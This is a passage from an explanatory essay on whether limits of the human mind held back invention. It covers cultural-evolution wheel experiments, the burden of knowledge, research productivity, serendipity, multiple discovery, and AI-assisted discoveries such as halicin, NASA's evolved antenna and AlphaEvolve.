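If each inventor can have only one idea in a lifetime, a thousand inventors produce a thousand ideas and a million produce a million. Output is a thousand times higher with the larger group, although every inventor is still working at the limit. If each could have two ideas, output would double in both cases. The acceleration is what one would expect if each person's brain imposed a constant limit while the population grew, as Kremer's theory assumes.

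Tools that helped people think, such as writing, are some evidence that human cognition limited earlier technology. Writing made up for poor memory and short lives, because a reader could learn from someone long dead. If memory and lifespan had not held people back, writing would have added little to technology. But most of the earliest writing recorded goods and debts rather than inventions, so its value to inventors came later and probably depended on other changes, such as cheap paper and printing.

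### The wheel experiment

Brains would matter less if people could improve a technology without understanding it. Maxime Derex, who studies cultural evolution, and three colleagues tested this in the wheel experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2019. They asked university students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12<sup>4</sup> = 20,736 possible arrangements.

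The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being made to spin, and on its centre of mass. Moving weights closer to the axle reduces the moment of inertia. Moving the top and downhill weights outwards shifts the centre of mass and helps the wheel to start, but it also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the best arrangement is a compromise.

The experiment worked as follows:

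1. A student chose the four positions on a computer. An experimenter set the weights and released the wheel, and the computer showed its speed. Each student had five attempts.
2. The next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, then had five attempts of their own. Five students in a row made a chain, with each one standing for a generation. There were 14 chains.
3. After the five attempts, each student took a test of understanding. It showed ten pairs of wheels and asked which of each pair would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

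Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's wheels were fast, so they had a reason to pass on good ones.

| Average result | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed, metres per hour | 123.6 | 145.7 | About 154, the maximum |
| Test score out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 | About 3.3, by guessing |

The fifth students built wheels that made up about 70% of the difference between the speed of the first students' wheels and the maximum, but they understood the wheels no better than the first students had.

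In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters. Speed rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 students who inherited one, six received both principles, 32 received one, and 18 received neither. Students who had read only that the weights should be near the axle mostly tried balanced wheels, so they had little chance to discover that an unbalanced wheel might start faster. Students who inherited one principle did better on test questions about it and worse on questions about the other.

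The students favoured arrangements that were heavier at the top and on the downhill side, so they were not searching at random. Some of their knowledge of how things move may have come from everyday life or school. The experiment therefore shows that a device can improve without its users understanding it better, but not that understanding is useless.

### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, which explains how they came to repeat the experiment, they point out that "no difference" was always the wrong answer. A student who assumed that the three answers were equally common would have chosen it about a third of the time, and so could have scored at most about 6.7 out of 10 even if they understood the wheel perfectly.

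This objection explains low scores better than it explains the lack of improvement, because every generation faced the trap. A stronger criticism is that the original experiment was too small to rule out a modest gain. Its 95% range for the change in score per generation ran from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25. A gain of 0.25 points per generation would add up to a whole point over four handovers.

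The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle, wrote two new tests with 24 items, four possible answers and no "no difference" option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues reported that this time understanding rose along with speed. People who worked on the wheel without inheriting anything also came to understand it better, while the control group understood less. The team concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, helps people acquire and improve a technology and makes what they learn from others more useful.

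In a follow-up study, Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues (2022, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*) gave participants only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. The wheels and the understanding of them still improved, and the solutions in different chains grew more alike. If participants had been copying blindly, the missing information should have hurt their results more, so they seem to have worked out some of it themselves.

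Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why the first two teams disagreed. In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, they tested 90 people in Gothenburg, in 18 chains of five. They kept the original ten pairs of wheels, removed the "no difference" option, and graded each person's written theory from 0 to 4. Scores on the pairs rose only slightly, but the theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations. People with better theories tended to build faster wheels, while scores on the pairs had no clear connection with either speed or the quality of the theories. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because it asked people to compare finished wheels, although they had practised adjusting wheels.

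These experiments all measured whether understanding and speed rose together, which cannot show whether one caused the other. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, of technology, changed how much reasoning could help. They divided 450 people into three groups, each with 30 chains of five:

| Group | What people saw | How arrangements paid |
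|---|---|---|
| Technical reasoning | A simulated wheel rolling down a track | According to the wheel's speed |
| Causal reasoning | Four sliders, with no mention of a wheel | Exactly as for the wheel |
| Cultural transmission only | The same four sliders | At random, but always the same for the same arrangement |

The third group had no pattern to understand, so people could improve only by finding a better arrangement by luck and passing it on. Payments still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation, out of a maximum of 40 pence per attempt, so improvement does not require reasoning. But people who had a pattern to work with earned about 11 pence more per attempt on average.

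Some of that advantage was accidental. People like symmetrical arrangements, and a symmetrical wheel with equal weights always rolls. Saral and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 450 people, in which one weight was heavier and the aim was to make the wheel roll as slowly as possible without stopping. Having a real pattern was now worth about 4 pence per attempt. Most of the benefit came in the first three generations. After that, the best arrangements were close to ones that failed completely, and a rough idea of how the wheel worked no longer helped much. Seeing the wheel gave no advantage over seeing the sliders in either experiment. The results count against Osiurak's view that people use a special skill for physical objects, but support his broader claim that reasoning speeds up improvement.

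The students' poor theories matter as much for premise 3 as their success without good ones. Researchers who credit culture rather than reasoning often say that real tools have too many interacting parts for anyone to understand fully. Tightening a bowstring to make the arrow faster, for example, may also increase vibration and make the bow worse overall. *Cultural evolution* (2021), a commentary on a study of bow-making among the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. If so, culture was making up for a limit of the brain. A computer programmed with the wheel's equations can compare all 20,736 arrangements almost instantly, so it doesn't need five generations.

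That advantage depends on someone having worked out the equations. Högberg and colleagues also point out that the wheel task left no room for invention in the usual sense. Participants could not add a fifth spoke or replace the wheel with a sledge. Reasoning may matter more for changes like these than for adjusting four weights.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in a 2009 paper that scientific progress makes life harder for the next generation of inventors. People are born knowing nothing, and they have to learn what others have found before they can add to it. As knowledge grows, they can study for longer or specialise more narrowly. If they specialise, they need colleagues who know the rest. Jones called this the burden of knowledge, and tested it on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century, using the ages of tens of thousands of inventors:

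| What should happen if the burden is growing | What Jones found |
|---|---|
| Inventors start later | Age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade |
| Inventors specialise more | The chance of switching to another field between patents fell by about 6% per decade |
| Inventors work in larger teams | The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade |

In another study, Jones found that the average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their great advances rose by about six years during the twentieth century, which is also about 0.6 years per decade. Those at the end of the century began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than those at the beginning, and did not make up for the late start by being more productive in old age.

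Each trend could have another cause. Email and cheap travel make it easier to work in teams, and expensive equipment makes it necessary. Young scientists may stay in training longer because jobs are scarce. A natural experiment helps separate these explanations. When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere gained access to a large body of work that had been hard to obtain. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found that collaboration then increased more in the branches of mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong. Email had reached all branches of mathematics, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

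The burden of knowledge is the most direct modern evidence that the human brain has held technology back. It exists because people learn slowly and what they learned dies with them. Someone who could read and understand a whole field in a day would hardly notice it. The burden does not have to grow forever, since a good theory can replace many separate facts. A chemist who knows the periodic table, for example, can predict much about an element without having studied it. But judging by the figures, such simplifications do not seem to have kept up with the growth of knowledge.

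This supports premise 3 if the premise means that trained minds were in short supply, but it does not show that there are ideas no human could have. A larger population can also handle a growing burden by dividing it among more specialists, as long as they can find one another and communicate.

### Falling research productivity

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much progress the world gets for its research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as:

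research productivity = growth rate of a technology ÷ number of effective researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Keeping up that rate took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

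Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so an expensive machine counts as extra researchers. They also found declining research productivity in crop breeding and medicine. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, and research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

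The figures do not show what caused the decline. For chips, part of the cause is surely physical. Some parts of a modern transistor are only a few dozen atoms across, and more thinking would not make atoms smaller. Printing such small patterns also takes machines that cost well over $100 million each. But the burden of knowledge would produce the same decline, because researchers who train for longer and understand less of the whole chip contribute less. How hard a problem is also depends on who is trying to solve it. A search through millions of possible materials is hopeless for one chemist but may be manageable for a machine.

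Measured research productivity depends heavily on the unit of output. Bloom and colleagues counted doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. The twenty-first doubling added about a million times as many transistors as the first, so counting transistors added would make chip research look more than 50,000 times as productive as before, rather than one-eighteenth as productive. For the whole economy, Thomas Philippon argued in 2022 that productivity tends to grow by a constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If he is right, part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from expecting exponential growth.

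Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that as research takes in a larger share of the workforce, it has to recruit people with less talent for it, because the most able tend to go into research first. The average researcher then achieves less even if the problems are no harder. This explanation would support premise 3, because a shortage of very able people is a limit of human brains.

Teresa Fort and four colleagues made the broadest later challenge in 2025, using 46 years of patenting by American firms. They found that researchers were producing more patents each, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and that the link between patents and a firm's growth had been fairly stable. They concluded that growth was getting harder to find, not ideas. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because firms can divide one idea among several patents. But if Fort and colleagues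 are right, slower economic growth is weak evidence that people are running out of ideas or of the ability to have them. Their findings do not affect Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips, because those are based on transistor counts.

### Inventions that came late

If good ideas were scarce, some inventions should have appeared long after people had the materials to build them and a reason to use them. The usual example is the bicycle. In 1817 the German inventor Karl Drais rode a wooden machine with two wheels in line, steering with the front wheel and pushing himself along with his feet. A skilled wheelwright could have built one centuries earlier.

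Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asked in a 2019 essay why the bicycle took so long to appear. Earlier inventors had tried to build human-powered carriages with three or four wheels, but these were too heavy to be practical. Drais's idea was to make something closer to a mechanical horse, and it was not obvious that a rider could balance on it. Nobody sold many machines with pedals on the front wheel for nearly another half-century, although cranks were an ancient device. Up to this point, the lack of an idea seems to have held the bicycle back.

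But these early machines were heavy and uncomfortable, and most people had no use for them. The practical bicycle of the 1880s needed light wheels with wire spokes, ball bearings, a strong, precisely made chain and, from 1888, air-filled tyres. Manufacturers could not have made these cheaply in 1700. A bicycle also needed buyers with money to spare and a reasonable surface to ride on. Crawford gave most weight to economic growth and a culture that encouraged invention. A missing idea therefore delayed the first bicycle, but a useful one also had to wait for materials and demand.

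Other inventions that look late had different things missing:

| Invention | What people already had | What seems to have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle, England, 1733 | Looms, wood and cord | An idea |
| Ether in surgery, Boston, 1846 | Ether, since the sixteenth century | Someone to recognise its use and persuade surgeons |
| Suitcase on wheels, widely sold from the 1970s | Wheels and suitcases | Mainly demand |
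| Wheeled carts in ancient Mexico | Small clay animals on wheels | Probably animals to pull them |

The flying shuttle is the clearest case for premise 3. For thousands of years weavers had passed the shuttle through the threads by hand, so cloth wider than one weaver's reach needed two people. John Kay's device sent the shuttle across the loom when the weaver pulled a cord. It used no new material or science, and anyone who wove for a living had a reason to want it.

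Ether anaesthesia was delayed for a different reason. In 1800 the chemist Humphry Davy suggested that nitrous oxide, another anaesthetic, might relieve pain during operations, but surgeons did not act on this for more than forty years. The idea had been proposed, and the failure was in testing it and recognising that it mattered. The wheeled suitcase is weaker evidence that human brains held technology back. Wheeled luggage existed before it became popular, but most travellers had little reason to buy it while porters were easy to find and few people flew.

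Hindsight makes all these inventions look easier than they were. The examples are also unrepresentative, because writers collect the surprising cases and ignore devices that appeared as soon as they were possible. But people are just as likely to underestimate how much human thinking delayed technology, because nobody can list the simple inventions that are still missing today.

When a technology was missing an idea, nothing suggests that the idea was beyond human ability. Kay had the same kind of mind as other weavers, and they understood his shuttle as soon as they saw it. Most people who could have thought of it were weavers, and few had the time or the habit of looking for a better way. Faster thinkers, or more people looking, might have found it sooner. One could test directly whether such ideas are still scarce by having AI systems look for useful devices that manufacturers could have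 made fifty years ago but never did, and seeing whether anybody buys them.

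## How much invention owed to luck

Some inventions may have come late because they depended on an accident rather than a cleverer inventor. This is consistent with Premise 1, under which luck often helped. If accidents were essential, a machine that could only think would lack something that past inventors had. But if other people would soon have found the same things, luck mostly determined who found them first.

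### Four kinds of serendipity

The writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754 for discoveries that people make, by accident and good sense, while looking for something else. Researchers now use it more widely. Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorted cases by whether the finder was working on a particular problem, and by what the finding solved. He named the four resulting types after Walpole and three later writers:

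| Type | What the finder was doing | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Working on a defined problem | A different problem | In 1943, investigators sent to find the cause of an explosion saw that mustard gas had lowered soldiers' white blood cell counts, which led to chemotherapy |
| Mertonian | Working on a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear had spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
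| Bushian | Nothing in particular | An existing problem | In 1844 Horace Wells saw a man who had breathed laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask, saw that a film inside held the pieces together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

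Yaqub collected 118 examples of lucky discoveries, starting from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton and requiring only that each story be plausible. Merton had written himself reminders to check such stories but could not confirm most of them. The collection is therefore good evidence that lucky discoveries vary, but it cannot show how common they are.

A discovery's type can also depend on where the story starts. Someone who heard only about the hot stove would not guess that Goodyear was already trying to solve a problem. Some of the cases involve little luck in the ordinary sense. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan was the 606th preparation in a series. Each test gave him another chance of success, and a machine that ran tests faster could have found the drug sooner.

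Yaqub thinks serendipity usually takes some combination of a theory that the result contradicts, a person with the habits or instruments to notice the result, an error or a spill, and contact with people who can explain or develop it. An accident alone may lead nowhere for years. In 1883 Thomas Edison observed electricity crossing a vacuum from a hot filament to a metal wire. He patented a voltage indicator that used the effect, although BBVA OpenMind's *Why Edison Didn't Win a Nobel Prize* says he saw no practical use for it and moved on after describing it in his notebook. The first electronic valve came only in 1904, from the English engineer John Ambrose Fleming.

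### Penicillin

In September 1928 the bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London. Mould had grown on a dish of staphylococcus bacteria, and the bacteria near it were dying. A stray spore alone could not have caused this, because penicillin kills bacteria while they are growing and does little to a colony that has already formed. The mould must have started growing before the bacteria. Ronald Hare, who had worked in the same department, later argued that a cool spell followed by warmer weather had made this possible.

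Fleming was well prepared to notice that a mould was stopping bacteria. Some years earlier, a drop from his runny nose had dissolved bacteria on a dish, which led him to discover lysozyme, a natural antibacterial substance. But according to *The virtue of innovation*, John Burdon Sanderson and Joseph Lister had both seen a mould stop bacteria 58 years before he did, and a book with a 60-page section on similar effects had just come out.

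Fleming published his finding about penicillin in 1929 and his assistants tried to purify it, but he did not turn it into a treatment. *Phenotypic drug discovery* is therefore a little unfair in saying that he did not pursue it further. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues at Oxford took up the work about ten years later. They cured infected mice in 1940. In 1941 they treated a policeman, who began to recover but died when the penicillin ran out.

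Luck also helped increase the supply of penicillin. Researchers in Illinois found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, greatly increased the yield. Mary Hunt, a laboratory aide, noticed a mouldy cantaloupe in a fruit market, and its mould produced far more penicillin than Fleming's. This find was only partly luck, because the laboratory was already collecting moulds from many places in search of a better one.

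The accident took a few weeks, while testing and production took well over a decade. Faster thinking might have shortened that time somewhat, but wider reading might have helped more, since the effect was known for decades before anybody made a medicine from it. The world would probably have had antibiotics even without Fleming's dish. In 1939 René Dubos, in New York, found an antibacterial substance by deliberately searching soil for microbes that attack bacteria. Selman Waksman's laboratory in New Jersey found streptomycin in 1943 by a similar search.

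### Measured shares of unplanned findings

Famous stories are a poor guide to how often luck matters. Sampat and Yaqub (2015), in a conference paper also called *Serendipity*, started from the idea that it is "a hypothesis, not a fact". Several groups of researchers have counted unplanned findings, but they counted different things:

| What researchers counted | What they counted as unplanned | Share |
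|---|---|---|
| European patents | The invention was an unexpected by-product of a research project | 11% |
| American patents | The same | About 11% |
| Japanese patents | The same | About 3.5% |
| Drugs on the market | An accident in the laboratory or clinic helped the discovery | 5.8% |
| Drugs on the market | The same, or the drug is a chemical derivative of one that an accident helped people find | 24% |
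| Publications from American medical grants | The publication had at least one subject category that the grant lacked | 70% |
| Publications from American medical grants | The publication had no subject category in common with the grant | 13% |

The patent figures rely on inventors' own accounts. Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007), in *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, describe a 2003 survey of about 9,000 patents in six countries. About 37% of these patents were the intended result of a research project. Nagaoka and Walsh (2009), in *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, asked similar questions about inventions with patent protection in Europe, Japan and the United States, and found that about half were intended results in both Japan and the United States. RIETI, the Japanese research institute behind this survey, suggests that unexpected by-products are rarer in Japan because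 firms there focus more on improving their existing business.

ScienceAlert, drawing on Pagan Kennedy's book *Inventology*, reported a much higher figure from a 2005 survey, in which half of patents came from "serendipitous" processes. Adding up all the patents in the European survey that inventors attributed to something other than the goal of a research project gives a similar figure, about 55%. But that includes expected by-products and ideas that came up in an inventor's ordinary job, neither of which is an accident.

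The drug figures come from a count of 1,437 medicines. Accidents helped people find 84 of them, and chemists derived another 263 from those, or about three for each. Counting only the accidental discoveries can therefore understate how much accidents mattered. Yaqub traces a chain of at least eight lucky findings that ends with mass-produced penicillin. One was the first coal-tar dye, which William Perkin discovered by accident while trying to make quinine. But *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (2025) concludes that purely accidental drug discoveries are rare. Typically, someone makes a chance observation, often in laboratory animals, and researchers then test it deliberately in patients.

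In *Unexpectedness in medical research*, Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues (2024) examined over 90,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency sorts its grants into subject categories, so they trained software on the grants and used it to sort the resulting publications into the same categories. They found that 70% of the publications fell into a category that their grant did not, or 58% when they merged similar categories, such as two that both concerned tobacco. A new category doesn't always mean the result was a surprise, since a cancer researcher who publishes something about diabetes may have planned to. Aslan and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers to find out.

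The stricter definitions give roughly 3% to 13%. For patents the true figure may be higher, since inventors can forget an accident or prefer not to mention it.

### Simultaneous discovery

A discovery can involve luck and still be almost certain to happen, if enough people are looking. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It included calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge they require. If Newton had died young, the world would still have had calculus from Leibniz, so Newton's luck made little difference to whether calculus was invented.

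Merton went further in 1961 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have only one finder because everyone else working on them stopped when they heard the news. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, most of which had two finders.

Critics object that such lists put different things under one name. The historian Thomas Kuhn studied a dozen men who had a claim to the idea of energy conservation and found that they had not all said the same thing. The economist Jacob Schmookler made a similar complaint about inventions, because a word like "steamboat" covers many different machines. Yaqub cites Susan Cozzens's suggestion that multiples may partly result from how scientists settle disputes over who was first, since they have to decide how similar two findings are.

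The lists also leave out discoveries made only once, so they cannot show what proportion of all discoveries are multiples. The discoveries in a multiple are sometimes decades apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The discovery may have been inevitable, but luck could still have changed its date by a generation.

### How many discoveries people miss

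Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested in 1963 that chance alone could produce roughly the pattern that Merton and Barber had found. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching for a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples get one hand, some get several, and some get none. If λ (lambda) is the average number of successful finders for each possible invention, and they search independently, the probability that exactly k people find a given one is:

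P(k) = λ<sup>k</sup> × e<sup>−λ</sup> ÷ k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. Statisticians call this the Poisson distribution. The probability that nobody finds the invention is e<sup>−λ</sup>.

| Average number of finders (λ) | Never found | Found once | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

For a thousand possible discoveries with an average of one finder each, the formula predicts that 184 will have two finders, 61 three, 15 four, and about four will have five or more. Merton and Barber's figures were 179, 51, 17 and 17. The match is close except in the last group, which has about four times as many cases as predicted. Some problems probably attracted far more searchers than others. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later collected 579 multiple discoveries and found a similar pattern. The 37% that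 nobody found is only deduced from the formula, because no one can count missed discoveries.

If machines tripled the average number of successful finders per possible invention from 1 to 3, the share of possible inventions that somebody finds would rise from 63% to 95%. Tripling the effort would produce only about 50% more inventions, because much of the extra effort would go into inventions that people would have found anyway. If the average started at 0.1, tripling it would raise the share from about 10% to 26%, so more searchers help most, proportionally, in neglected fields.

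The formula also assumes that searchers spread out evenly. If half of the possible inventions have an average of 1.9 finders each and the other half only 0.1, the overall average is still 1, but people find only 47% of the inventions. Tripling the number of searchers in the same proportions raises this to 63%, which the original searchers could have reached by spreading out evenly. Copies of one AI model might crowd around the same inventions even more than people do.

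The set of possible inventions is not really fixed, either. If Arthur is right that new technologies combine older ones, each invention makes others possible, so inventions may never run out in the way the formula implies.

### How a model found halicin

Machines can replace some luck with a systematic search. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes, Regina Barzilay, James Collins and their colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported a new antibiotic that they had found as follows:

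1. They mixed 2,335 different molecules with *E. coli* bacteria and recorded which ones stopped the bacteria growing. 120 did.
2. They used the results to train a neural network to predict from a molecule's structure whether it would have this effect.
3. The network scored about 6,000 other molecules in a library of existing and experimental drugs.
4. The team tested the 99 with the highest scores, and 51 worked.
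5. From these they picked one that looked unlike known antibiotics and had low predicted toxicity.

Other researchers had investigated this molecule as a treatment for diabetes. The team called it halicin, after the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It killed several kinds of drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and treated infections in mice.

About 5% of the molecules in the first step worked, compared with 52% in the fourth. The two sets came from different collections, so the comparison is rough, but the network clearly reduced the amount of testing. A laboratory could have tested all 6,000 molecules without the network, but testing the 107 million that the team searched next would have been impractical. The team tested 23 of those and found eight that worked.

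People have often found second uses for drugs by accident. Yaqub describes a patient who took a new antihistamine for hives in 1947 and later mentioned that the ride to the doctor's office had not caused the usual nausea. The drug became Dramamine, a remedy for motion sickness. Researchers found halicin's second use, by contrast, through a deliberate search.

In 2023 members of the same group reported abaucin, which acts mainly on one dangerous species of hospital bacteria, and a new structural class of compounds that work against MRSA, a resistant form of staphylococcus. In 2025 they used AI to design molecules that were not in any library. They made 24 of these molecules; seven worked against bacteria, and two reduced infections in mice. None of these compounds had completed a clinical trial by the end of 2025, and like penicillin, they needed further development after their discovery.

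In each of these searches, people had decided in advance what to measure. A screen for molecules that stop bacteria growing will not reveal one that is useful in some other way. Pfizer was testing Viagra as a heart drug, and learned that it caused erections because trial participants had them.

### Larson's argument about chance

The writer Erik J. Larson thinks machines are badly suited to discoveries of this kind. He gives two reasons in Mind Matters' *Why Human Intelligence Thrives Where Machines Fail*. The first is that Fleming found penicillin through constant contact with his surroundings, which a system trained on fixed data does not have. The second is that a language model is built to give the statistically expected answer, whereas Fleming drew a conclusion from something unexpected. Copeland, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, gives some support to the first reason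 by arguing that most philosophers have looked for discovery inside the mind and neglected the encounter between mind and world.

Larson's other main example, the doctor John Snow, fits his argument less well. Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump in 1854, and Larson writes that the breakthrough came from data only in a trivial sense. But five years earlier, Snow had published his theory that water spread the disease. He then looked for evidence to test it, collecting a great deal of data on where the victims had lived and where they got their water.

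Larson is right that a machine needs some contact with the world to make a chance finding, but an automated laboratory can provide that contact. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that was six times as good at producing hydrogen as the one it started with. However, the robot measured only hydrogen, so it could not have detected that a mixture was useful for something else, such as glue.

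Researchers can also use machines to make chance discoveries more likely. In 2011 the chemist David MacMillan and two colleagues at Princeton described a method they called "accelerated serendipity". They used automated equipment to combine molecules that had no known reason to react, looked for unexpected products, and found a useful new reaction. In 2020 Lee Cronin's group in Glasgow had a robot produce as many different behaviours as it could in oil droplets, with no other target. It found about ten times as much variety as a random search, and its experiments showed that the droplets responded sharply to small changes in temperature.

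Larson's second reason is weaker in principle, because a system that can predict the expected result can also flag a result that doesn't fit. Fleming's dish was surprising only to someone who knew what a dish of bacteria should look like. In practice, AI systems have missed obvious oddities. In 2020 the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students made-up data on people's weight and daily steps. When plotted, the data formed a picture of a gorilla. Students told to test particular hypotheses were about five times less likely to notice it than students who just explored the data. In an informal test in early 2025, Chiraag Gohel gave similar data to two leading language models. Both plotted it, but neither mentioned the gorilla. Those models are now well out of date, and the students' results suggest that a narrow question can cause the same failure in people.

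Systems trained to look for oddities do much better. In January 2026 the European Space Agency announced that two of its astronomers, David O'Ryan and Pablo Gómez, had used a neural network to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in about two and a half days. They checked the images it rated as strangest and confirmed more than 1,300 unusual objects, including over 800 that were new to the scientific literature. Most were known types, such as merging galaxies or galaxies whose gravity bends the light from others behind them. Several dozen did not fit any existing category, and astronomers will have to find out whether any of these matter, probably with more telescope time.

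## What machines have discovered, and which steps were theirs

In the Hubble search, a neural network picked out strange images and astronomers worked out what the images showed. Most discoveries that people credit to AI involve a similar division of work, though headlines tend to name only one party. Testing premise 4, that machines can now take the inventive steps themselves, requires asking, for each case, who chose the problem, proposed the solution, tested it, recognised that it mattered and passed it on.

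### The ST5 antenna

In March 2006 NASA launched three small satellites on a mission called Space Technology 5, or ST5, to try out new equipment in orbit. Each carried a radio antenna made of short wires bent at odd angles, rather like a mangled paper clip. No engineer had drawn it. Gregory Hornby, Jason Lohn and Derek Linden had obtained the design from an evolutionary program, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection:

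1. The team wrote a formula that scored an antenna on how well it would send and receive in the directions the mission needed.
2. The program produced a batch of random antennas. Each was a list of instructions, such as "add a length of wire" or "turn by this angle".
3. A simulator calculated how each antenna would behave, and the formula turned the result into a score.
4. The program dropped the worst antennas and made new ones by altering and mixing the instructions for the best. Then it scored those, and so on.
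5. Engineers built the most promising designs and measured them.

The mission's contractor had already designed an antenna by hand. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of the contractor's antennas was 38% efficient, compared with 93% for a pair of evolved ones. NASA then changed the planned orbit, which changed the directions in which the antenna had to work. The team adjusted the formula and, in less than a month, had the new design that flew on the mission.

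The program proposed the antenna's design, and nobody on the team could have predicted its shape. People did most of the rest. NASA chose the problem, the team defined what counted as a good antenna, and engineers measured the winning antenna before anyone trusted it. Before that, software tested the candidate designs using equations physicists had known since the nineteenth century.

Machines were therefore proposing useful designs well before chatbots existed. But the ST5 program could only extend and turn wires. Its instructions had no way to describe a flat antenna printed on a circuit board, so it could not have found one even if that had been the best design.

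### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar cycle on computer programs. A random change to a program nearly always breaks it, so AlphaEvolve uses a language model trained on a great deal of code to produce edits that have some chance of working.

A person gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may alter, and writes a scorer that runs any version and returns a number. AlphaEvolve puts some of the best versions so far into a prompt and asks one of Google's Gemini models to improve on them. The scorer runs each new version, and the good ones go into a database that supplies the next prompts. This cycle can repeat thousands of times without supervision.

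AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and then inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which have a second part that is a multiple of the square root of −1.

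Saving one multiplication in 49 sounds trivial, but the saving repeats in larger matrices. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix divides into a 4 by 4 arrangement of blocks five times over:

- with 49 multiplications at each level: 49<sup>5</sup> ≈ 282 million
- with 48 multiplications at each level: 48<sup>5</sup> ≈ 255 million

That is about 10% fewer. The practical gain is probably smaller, because computers spend much of their time on such jobs moving numbers in and out of memory.

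Earlier methods had used fewer than 49 multiplications, each with a restriction. Abraham Waksman published one with 46 in 1970, but it relies on *a* × *b* being equal to *b* × *a*. That is true of numbers but not of blocks, so the saving does not carry over to larger matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reached 47 in 2022, but only in an arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Within weeks of AlphaEvolve's announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also takes 48 and does not need complex numbers. People had extended the machine's result, much as Henrich and Muthukrishna would expect of a collective brain.

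Lowering the count from 49 to 48 was worthwhile only because mathematicians had spent half a century establishing which count to lower, though recognising the improvement took no insight. DeepMind tried the system on more than 50 open problems of this kind. The system matched the best known answer in about three quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth.

Mathematical results like these are discoveries, but AlphaEvolve has also produced inventions, meaning new devices, methods or substances that work. Google schedules work in its data centres with a program AlphaEvolve produced, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Genewein and colleagues also list improvements to chip circuits among the system's products.

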